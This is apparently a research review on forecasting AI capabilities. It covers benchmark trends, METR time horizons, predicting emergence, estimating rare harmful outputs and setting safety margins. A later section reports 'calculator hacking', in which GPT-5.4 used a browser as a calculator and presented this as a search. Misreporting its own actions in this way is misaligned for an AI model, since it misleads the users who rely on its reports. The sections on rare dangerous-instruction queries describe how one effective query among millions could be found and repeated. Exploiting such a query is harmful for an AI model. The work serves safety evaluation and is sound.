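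The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It predicts most scores reasonably well, but one number can't capture every difference between models. Claude models did better than predicted on software problems and worse on a benchmark that uses images. An earlier analysis of almost the same data found a similar pattern of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

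### A forecast for October 2028

The best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). Ho and colleagues extended this trend by three years and projected an ability of about 4.4 in October 2028.

To give that number a meaning, they related ability to METR's time horizons:

Horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

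The formula gives about 3 hours for GPT-5, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. For October 2028, Ho and colleagues give 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is wide because the formula is exponential, so gaining 0.67 units a year instead of 0.45 makes the horizon eleven times longer after three years. The 17-week figure is also approximate. An ability of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 forty-hour weeks.

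Ho and colleagues also backtested the method by extending the trend as it stood in September 2024, which slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that later raised the record was a reasoning model, a type that was only just appearing then. They chose the date to be as unfavourable to the method as possible, so a typical error would be smaller.

"Slightly" applies to the ability scale. A fit that let the data determine when the pace changed put the rate at 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. A forecaster who kept using the slower rate for a year after the change would have been 0.34 units too low, which is equivalent to a time horizon 3.5 times too short under the conversion formula. April 2024 is several months before the first reasoning models, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

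A developer would want to notice such a change as it happened. In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. If the chance that the pace had doubled was 20% before an alarm, the alarm would raise it only to 40%, even if the method never missed a real doubling.

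### Epoch's index in late 2026

Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Capabilities Index, but on a different scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives two reference points, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. One of Ho and colleagues' units therefore equals about 24 points, and their trend is about 13 points a year.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the trend predicts a top score of about 165 for October 2026. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led that autumn with 166. After a little over a year, the forecast was off by only about one point. In November, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which the trend had predicted for about seven months later.

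One model is not enough to establish a new trend, and a model's score can change. Epoch's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was 169, and the extra three points equal nearly three months of progress. The ranking of models also depends on the subject. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A developer worried about AI that writes software would do better to extend the software scores than the combined ones.

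### What a fixed computing budget can buy

A line drawn through release dates doesn't show why models improved. Developers have been spending more computing power on training and also using it more efficiently, and either could change. Ho and colleagues separated the two with a second formula:

C = k ln F + b

F is the amount of computing power used in training, and b rises as training methods improve. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much computing power adds about 0.39 units of ability. Better methods added about 0.3 units a year for a fixed amount of computing power.

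If that is right, better methods account for a little over half of the 0.55 units a year, and growing budgets for the rest. If budgets stopped growing, the 2028 forecast would drop from about 4.4 units to about 3.6, and time horizons would double every seven or eight months instead of every four.

The formula also gives a very rough estimate of how soon a developer with less money could catch up. With a tenth of the computing power, the developer would be 0.39 units behind, and better methods would close that gap in about 16 months. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, but across the LLaMA generations the figure ranges from no reduction to fiftyfold. They also assume that a better method helps small and large models equally, which is often untrue of scaling laws fitted to small experiments.

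### METR's November 2026 update

Forecasts of time horizons depend heavily on the doubling time. The longest horizon of any model in March 2025 was about one hour. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but saw signs that it had shortened to four months in 2024. Over the next 20 months, the horizon would grow to about 7 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 32 hours if it doubled every four.

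Kinniment and colleagues reported METR's results for November 2026, when the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the 24 hours that Cotra had predicted for the end of the year. That implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months since March 2025, so the faster rate was much closer. But METR had replaced the older suite, whose confidence intervals had become very wide, with harder tasks, and part of the change may come from the new tasks. METR estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to 47 hours by November 2026.

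The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. Its horizons cover tasks, mostly in software, whose answers a program can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Faisal (2026) describes the 27-hour horizon as about a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, although it is closer to three and a half working days. Faisal also notes that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

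Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for such errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

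If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the forecast date for reaching any given length by only about four months. Uncertainty about the doubling time matters more. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, the length of a month-long project, in about nine and a half months with METR's 3.6-month doubling time, but in about 18 months if horizons doubled every seven months.

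METR also added tasks that need judgement, and the results were weaker. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers assessed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

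METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so nobody can fit a reliable trend to them. A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" within a year is real progress, but it isn't enough to calculate a doubling time. A developer who applies the 3.6-month doubling time to work that needs judgement is assuming that both kinds of skill improve at the same rate.

### Will the trend continue?

Several curves can fit the same past data but diverge later. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a fixed date, to each of four measures of progress. It repeatedly fitted each curve to earlier results and checked its predictions against later ones, mainly those from the next six months.

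Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures: Epoch's index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described this progress best, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts at a programming problem and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on training for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of results on that measure from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

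Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. The choice of curve makes little difference over a few months but a large one over a few years. For example, one forecaster might expect the 27-hour horizon to double every 3.6 months, while another might expect each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before.

| Time from now | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
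|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 24 months | 2,700 hours | 37,000 hours |
| 36 months | 28,000 hours | no limit |

After six months, the difference between the two forecasts is far too small for METR's tests to detect. After two years, one forecast is for jobs that take about 16 months and the other is for jobs that take more than 18 years. A forecast's accuracy over six months is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate in the second or third year.

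A slowdown is just as hard to predict from the data, because growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at the start. METR decided against fitting a curve that levels off because time horizons had shown no sign of slowing, and tiny differences in the data would have led to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Forecasters can instead look at what drives the trend. Ho and colleagues suggest that budgets for computing power may grow more slowly, which would slow progress, or that AI may speed up AI research. There is now some evidence for the second possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report on Anthropic from early November ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March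 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup.

If METR is right, a trend line fitted to the years when people did nearly all the research will predict scores that are too low. But the lower end of METR's interval is a modest 30% increase, and the estimate covers only one company.

### Are the steps equal?

To extend a trend in test scores, a forecaster has to assume that equal gains in score reflect equal gains in capability. Some critics of benchmarks argue that scores can only rank models, because a higher score is evidence that a model is better at something but doesn't show how much better. Going from 10% to 20% on a test might require a minor improvement and going from 80% to 90% a major one, or the reverse. If so, test scores can't be used to answer questions such as "How fast is AI progressing?"

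The same objection applies to a latent ability value. Suppose three yearly models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. A researcher could relabel these abilities 2, 4 and 8, relabel the benchmarks' difficulties in the same way, and rewrite the formula to give exactly the same scores. Progress would then appear to accelerate. Ho and colleagues' straight line depends on their choice of an S-shaped curve, which the scores alone do not require.

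Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take humans. Hours are a real unit, which makes extending the trend seem safer, but an extra hour may not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by replacing METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Their version better predicted results held back from the fit. The curve was close to a straight line except for a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

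Steady progress can look like a sudden leap where difficulty barely rises with task length. If models improve by one unit of difficulty a year, and tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes differ by only 0.2 units, the horizon would grow 15-fold in about ten weeks without the models improving any faster. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their fit uses no release dates, so it doesn't assume that growth.

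This matters more for predicting future scores than for describing past ones. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take people weeks. To find out, METR would need reliable data on how long people take to do them, but most of the times in its new suite are estimates.

Forecasters don't need to prove that the steps are equal, though. They can choose whichever scale has allowed simple trends to predict later results, as Epoch did with its eight curves. It also helps if separate scales agree. Ho and colleagues' ability values accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a typical 62% for a single benchmark. This agreement makes the ability scale useful for short forecasts, but the scale shares many models and much of its subject matter with METR's tasks, so both scales could have unequal steps in the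 same place.

### Do the tasks represent the work that matters?

A trend can continue on a sound scale even when the tests cover the wrong tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own research work. According to Faisal's account, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also estimated the same models' time horizons on METR's scale from their scores on Epoch's index, and these were 33 and 41 times longer.

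If horizons on company work grow at METR's rate, even gaps this large only delay a forecast, as the table shows.

| Reason for a shorter horizon | Times shorter | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Human times consistently too long | 2.3 | 4 months |
| 80% success required instead of 50% | about 5 | 8 months |
| OpenAI's own work instead of METR's scale | 33 | 18 months |
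| Google's own work instead of METR's scale | 41 | 19 months |

Naam argues that they don't grow at that rate, and that the gap roughly tripled after June. But other figures in the OpenAI post that Naam used suggest otherwise. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. With the slopes of 0.6 to 0.8 common on METR's tasks, that rise implies a doubling every four or five months. It also puts the 50% horizon on OpenAI's work at a little over two hours, so the gap with METR's 27 hours is about twelvefold at that success rate.

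An 80% standard can also exaggerate the gap. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that alone would make the 80% horizon about a fifth as long.

Some of the gap is surely real. Hong found that the models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of its staff standard, and the judgement tasks in METR's update also suggest a real gap. Epoch warns that the acceleration it found is concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models intensively. These trends are a better basis for forecasting how soon AI will find flaws in software than how soon it will choose good research projects.

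### Gaps in the public record

Forecasters also have to work with whatever test results are public. About four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs in Ho and colleagues' data have no score. Many of the available scores come from outside Epoch, where testers generally used different scaffolds for different models. More than half of the 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few to test whether those benchmarks could predict time horizons.

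METR warns readers not to treat its published results as a complete record of the most capable models. It skips some models because it has too few staff to test them all, and in mid-2026 it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It also publishes only after a model is public, so its chart shows when outsiders could use an ability rather than when a company first had it. If companies start holding back their best models for longer, progress will seem to slow on the chart even if it has not.

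Missing details can hide errors in the growth rate as well as in the level. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, and has asked METR for the necessary data on who attempted which task. If the most skilled people did get the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an average professional's would be. The longest horizons would then be too short compared with the earlier ones, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

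The evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is even harder to check. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its November report. METR's researchers could examine that evidence when they estimated a twofold speedup, but outside forecasters have to either trust the estimate or leave it out of their forecasts.

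## Can a capability be detected before it shows in scores?

Forecasters can extend a trend only when scores change. They have no trend to extend if every model so far scores zero on a task, if the newest models all score near the top, or if a behaviour is so rare that it never came up in testing. Researchers have tried to get more information from such results by briefly training weak models on the task, measuring how close a model comes to misbehaving, and comparing how models reached answers that were all correct.

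### Fine-tuning as a preview

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) asked whether one can predict how strong a model must be for the sudden improvement known as emergence to start, using only models that are still guessing at the task. They measured a model's strength by its loss in predicting text. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes emergence start in weaker models, and that more training examples make it start in even weaker ones.

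1. Take saved versions of a small model from different points in its training, all scoring near chance when simply prompted.
2. Fine-tune them on random samples of the task's training examples, using samples of several sizes.
3. For each sample size, find the loss at which scores begin to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these starting points, and extend it down to the few examples that an ordinary prompt contains.

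The curve has the form

E = k (ln D)^α + C

Here D is the number of training examples and E is the loss at which scores begin to rise. The other three constants come from the fit. Suppose α is 1, and scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.5 with 4,000 examples, 2.4 with 400 and 2.3 with 40. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers this loss by 0.1, so a model given only four examples in its prompt should begin to improve at a loss of 2.2. A scaling law for loss then gives the computing power needed to reach that loss.

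Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of freely available models. They made forecasts from versions of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the forecast fell within 0.1 of the true starting point, which was their standard for success. They then left out the better versions of the small model to see how early a forecast could still succeed.

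| Benchmark | Lead, as a multiple of computing power |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 |

On MMLU, for example, the first model to improve used 4.3 times as much computing power as the best model in the earliest successful forecast. The earliest successful forecasts are the best cases, and on school mathematics, one forecast failed even though another, made with weaker models, had succeeded.

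The standard for success is also fairly loose. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Without fine-tuning, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that improvement would begin at a loss 0.15 lower, which they expected from a model with about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the forecast loss could put the jump at a model two or three times too large or too small. They couldn't check the forecast because they had no larger model trained on the same data.

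A fourfold lead is short compared with the thousandfold lead that Snell and colleagues cite from OpenAI, which predicted GPT-4's results on tasks that smaller models could already partly do. The method also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, which may not hold for a different design or for a model trained on another model's outputs. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills. The method also needs training data, and the most informative samples often contain a few hundred examples. To test for a dangerous ability, the developer would have to collect examples of the dangerous work and train a model to do it.

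Later methods forecast further ahead. The hinted scaling laws of 2026 predicted a score on school mathematics from models with a thousandth of the computing power, although the small models had help from a more capable one. The precision of any such forecast is limited, however. Baherwani and colleagues found, when they examined repeated training runs, that the same ability appeared at different points even in models of the same size. A forecaster should therefore give a range for when the next model will gain an ability, even if the method is perfect on average.

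*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) accounts for the random variation by forecasting each training run separately. The forecasts rely on precursors, internal changes known to come before the ability. To measure false alarms, the researchers built 33 models that could never gain the ability. A simple rule based on training loss ranked the runs by when the ability would appear as well as the precursor-based forecasts did, but it typically gave only 50 training steps of warning. The work covers small models and abilities whose precursors researchers already understand, so developers can't yet use it to anticipate an unfamiliar ability in a large model.

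### One query in 100,000

Tests can also miss abilities that a finished model shows only rarely. If a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to one query in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries will miss this 99% of the time, but it will happen about 100 times in ten million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from tests in which none occurred.

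A single reply may not contain harmful instructions, but every query has some probability of producing them, and that probability is informative even when it is tiny. For one specific harmful sentence, Jones and colleagues calculated it directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word. To cover any useful instructions, they had the model answer each query 100 to 500 times and counted the harmful replies. This takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that takes less, which steers the model towards harmful replies and then corrects the estimate for the steering.

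The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Jones and colleagues treat the highest score in a test of 1,000 queries as the level that about one query in 1,000 reaches, the next highest as the level that one in 500 reaches, and so on. They fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of their rarity, and extend it to rarer queries. They base the straight line on extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data looks like. They assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line on this scale.

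If one test query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the instructions, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance, the line gives these forecasts.

| One query in | Chance of producing the instructions | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 10 million | 11% | forecast |

No query in the test came close to working reliably. But the most effective of ten million queries would work about one time in nine, and anyone who found it could repeat it.

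Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 AI-written queries for each. They forecast how likely the most effective query out of 10,000 to 90,000 was to work. The typical error was a factor of about 100 when the test had 100 queries, and about 20 when it had 1,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high.

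Those errors are large, but many of the probabilities were extremely small because each was for one exact sentence. The method was more accurate at estimating what share of queries would exceed a given probability of producing a key word. Its typical error was a factor of six or seven, compared with several thousand for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which any useful instructions counted as a success. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the most effective query would work more than half the time.

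A forecast of this kind predicts how often a model will do something, while a capability evaluation tests whether it can. But a model that gives correct instructions even once in a million queries must be able to give them.

### Do future queries resemble past ones?

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their simulated deployment from the same pool, and the deployment was at most about a thousand times larger than the test. Real services handle billions of queries from people who learn from failed attempts. The method therefore depends on the mix of queries staying similar over time and on the line staying straight well beyond the range anyone has checked.

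Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. They forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They also show mathematically that the forecast can be far too low when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a behavior, a test of a million prompts will probably not include one, but ten billion prompts in deployment will include about a hundred. The scores of the common prompts may contain no sign of the rare ones, in which case no way of extrapolating from those scores can help.

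Their solution is to fine-tune the model so that its riskiest responses do follow a straight line, penalising it during training whenever a forecast from a small sample is wrong. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic messages, it typically cut the forecast error for one small model to about a third.

The best evidence on how much queries change comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write its own. They counted how often the new model misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error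 of 1.5-fold across several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, which could not fully reproduce the tools the model uses. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. This is reassuring about ordinary use from one model to the next, but less so about attackers, who have a reason to change what they ask. The replays also can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so developers still have to extrapolate for those.

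The rate of a rare behaviour has no meaning without a stated mix of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often twelve models produce runaway answers, such as extremely long ones. They searched in stages rather than extrapolating from a trend line. If one prompt in ten passes a first threshold and one in ten of those passes a higher one, the combined rate is one in 100. Adding stages makes it possible to estimate the rates of very rare events with only a few hundred prompts. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates to expect in real use.

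### Comparing correct answers

Models that have saturated a benchmark still leave transcripts of how they solved its tasks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether these transcripts can show how capable a model is.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release, with seven or eight in most groups, and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They drew tasks from existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and hacking. A task counted as saturated if the three best models in the earlier group all solved it. The researchers gave the prediction methods only correct solutions to saturated tasks. They used the remaining, harder tasks only to measure the newer models' true ability, on a scale much like the latent capability values used to extend trends.

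In the most successful method, a language model acts as a judge. It reads two correct solutions to the same task and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. The researchers already knew the abilities of the earlier models, so they could work out how the judge's choices relate to real differences:

ln(wins / losses) = k × difference in ability

Suppose k is 0.8 and the judge prefers a new model's solution to an earlier model's in 75 comparisons out of 100. Then ln(75/25) is about 1.1, and dividing by k suggests that the new model should be about 1.4 units more capable than the earlier one. The final estimate averages the estimates from comparisons with all the earlier models. The table shows the mean squared error for 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

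| Domain | Scores only | With judges |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Hacking | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

The judges cut the overall error 5.3-fold, but the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and hacking. In coding, the method also worked for six models from companies that hide their models' reasoning, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This matters because the most capable models usually come from such companies.

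However, this comparison overstates the judges' advantage, because the scores-only method gives every new model the average ability of the earlier group, as if progress had stopped. In coding, average ability rose by about one unit between late 2025 and early 2026, so a forecaster who assumed the usual progress would also have done much better than the scores-only method. The size of the cut also depends on how saturation is defined. It shrank from 5.3-fold to about 1.5-fold when a task counted as saturated only if all the earlier models had solved it.

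The results were less consistent over a longer period. When the researchers repeated the exercise for mathematics and science back to early 2024, the judges did no better than the scores-only method in four of the ten cases. Three of those four were in mathematics, including the most recent case, early 2026.

The worst failure came with the first reasoning models in early 2025. Judges chosen from late-2024 models underestimated the reasoning models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a question with a typical slope of 1, underestimating a model by 2.5 units means predicting a 50% success rate when the true rate is 92%. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judges roughly halved the squared error but left it far above the error for ordinary models of the same period. Older comparison models also made the estimates less accurate. In science, the error for early-2026 models rose from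 0.25 with comparison models from the previous half-year to more than 10 with models from 2023.

One of the study's examples suggests why the method is fragile. Two models answered a physics question correctly, and the judge preferred the solution with a full derivation, which came from the more capable model. But the judge missed a mistake in the derivation, so its choice depended only on the derivation being there. If less capable models learn to write out long derivations, the same preference will mislead the judge. More comparisons would not fix this, and in some tests the estimates got worse with more tasks.

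### What has to stay the same

Each method works only while some relationship continues to hold.

| Method | What must not change | What it can anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning small models | The abilities that come with a given loss | An untrained model of the same kind |
| Extending the line of riskiest queries | The mix of queries, and the straightness of the line | The same model in much wider use |
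| Judging correct answers | How the solutions of stronger and weaker models differ | The level of a new model that has outgrown its tests |

Of the three methods, only fine-tuning is one that developers can use to anticipate a more capable successor before anyone trains it. Judges can help only once the new model exists, although that may be well before anyone has built a harder test. Reasoning models are a problem for both methods. They came from a change in training, so the loss of earlier models would have predicted their abilities poorly. Their solutions also looked different from those the judges had learned to compare.

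The forecast of rare behaviours accounts for what a model can achieve with extra effort only when that effort consists of more queries of the same sort, not a better scaffold or fine-tuning by an attacker. A developer could repeat the forecast after each improvement in elicitation, measuring every query's probability again with the new setup.

None of the three finds an ability that nobody thought to test, because each starts from a task or behaviour that someone has named. OpenAI's replayed conversations come closer, because Williams and colleagues also had an automated system search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not on their list. They report that this search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But the replays reuse what people asked an earlier model, so they are unlikely to reveal an ability that nobody would have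 thought to ask that model for.

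## How much margin should a safety decision leave for what tests miss?

Forecasts of what the next model will do contain errors, and some abilities appear without any warning sign that testers know to look for. A developer can allow for this by acting before tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level. The safety margin is the distance between the test result that triggers action and the level thought dangerous. A wider margin protects against larger errors, but it also imposes safeguards or delays on more models that would have done no harm.

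### Warning signs and the time they leave

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for future models, drawn from the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

1. Work out how future AI systems could cause harm.
2. Identify precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones.
3. Design proxy tasks for the precursors.
4. Try to get the current model to do those tasks.
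5. If it succeeds, stop development or release until there are sufficient precautions.

Suppose a developer worries that a future model could break into a well-defended company network unaided, and treats the ability to break into a small practice network as an early warning sign. If a model breaks into the practice network in March and no model can break into the company network before December, the developer has nine months to prepare. But if the next model gains both abilities at once, the developer may discover the warning sign and the danger in the same round of tests.

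The procedure therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, in time and computing power, will be large enough for testers to notice the precursor and for the developer to respond. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can justify this assumption, because there is no method for predicting whether there will be a gap or how large it will be. Both abilities might depend on a third, such as planning, and appear together when it improves.

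Barnett and Thiergart list six further assumptions, some easier to defend than others. A regulator could probably track everything that goes into a new model if developers had to report it honestly. It is also plausible that models must gain some abilities before others. For example, a model that can't write basic programs won't write complicated ones with a hidden back door. But nobody can show this rigorously for the precursor abilities that evaluators use. Forecasters might earn trust by building a record of accurate predictions, but in 2024 they had no such record, and Barnett and Thiergart warned that there may be few generations of models left in which to build one. Since then, trend lines have predicted combined benchmark scores well for about a year at a time, which is useful but does little to help predict any particular danger.

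### Working out a margin

If a developer tests every T months and ability doubles every d months, the ability of its best model grows between tests by a factor of

2^(T/d)

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests held six months apart. A model that falls just short of the trigger in one round could have a successor with a horizon 3.2 times as long by the next, so the trigger has to be below a third of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of seven months, the factor is only 1.8.

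Better elicitation also increases the margin needed. If outsiders could double a model's result with a better scaffold or longer runs, the developer has to double the margin.

| Time until the developer can act | Doubling every 3.6 months | The same, if elicitation could double the result | Doubling every 7 months | The same, if elicitation could double the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
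| 6 months | 3.2 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

The nine-month row also fits a developer that tests every six months and then needs three months to put safeguards in place.

Suppose a developer thinks a model would be dangerous if it could complete month-long projects (167 working hours) half the time. If the developer tests every six months, and the length of task that models can complete half the time doubles every 3.6 months, it should act when the measured length reaches about 53 hours. If better elicitation could double the measured length, it should act at 26 hours. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, so a developer using the 26-hour threshold would already have had to act.

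The calculation assumes that ability grows steadily, but it rises in steps as new models are released. METR's time-horizon estimate rose 2.4-fold within three months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while steady growth at the current rate would have given at most a 1.8-fold rise. The estimates for both models were very uncertain, so some of the jump may be noise. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of its argument about misaligned models.

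The developer also has to know at what level models become dangerous. If they become dangerous at 80 hours instead of 167, a trigger of 53 hours leaves a margin of a factor of only 1.5. The developer also has to test its most capable model, even if it uses that model only internally, and act on the result at once.

Multiplying margins can also produce a larger margin than necessary. Suppose the developer allows for two unrelated errors, each with the same small chance of exceeding a factor of two. Multiplying gives a factor of four, but both errors are unlikely to be that large at once. If the errors follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, their combined effect has that same small chance of exceeding a factor of about 2.7. The allowance for growth between tests can't be reduced this way, because the developer should expect all of that growth to occur.

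### How long do tests take to notice?

So far the calculation has assumed that the next round of tests will catch a model that has crossed the trigger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model in which tests can miss it. They place all dangers on a single scale, y. At time t, the AI system's true level is y_t, and testers report the highest level that any test detects. The sensitivity r(y) describes how readily the tests detect danger at each level, and a test for a level the system hasn't reached always fails. The probability that testers have noticed a system crossing a threshold y* is then

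P = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du)

where the integral runs from y* to y_t. If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)).

For example, if we measure danger in doublings of the time horizon and k is 1, there is a 63% chance that the tests have shown the danger by the time the system is one doubling past the threshold. The chance reaches 95% only at three doublings. On average, the highest level detected is about 1/k below the true level, which is about one doubling in this example. The next table converts the delay into months.

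| Sensitivity k, per doubling | Chance of detection one doubling past the threshold | Months until 95% chance, doubling every 3.6 months | Months until 95% chance, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 22 | 42 |
| 1 | 63% | 11 | 21 |
| 2 | 86% | 5 | 10 |

A developer can make up for insensitive tests with a wider margin. When k is 1, the developer needs a threshold three doublings below the dangerous level, an eightfold margin, to be 95% sure of noticing before a system becomes dangerous. When k is 2, a 2.8-fold margin is enough. If doubling spending on tests doubles k, it halves the delay in noticing, but each further halving costs twice as much as the one before.

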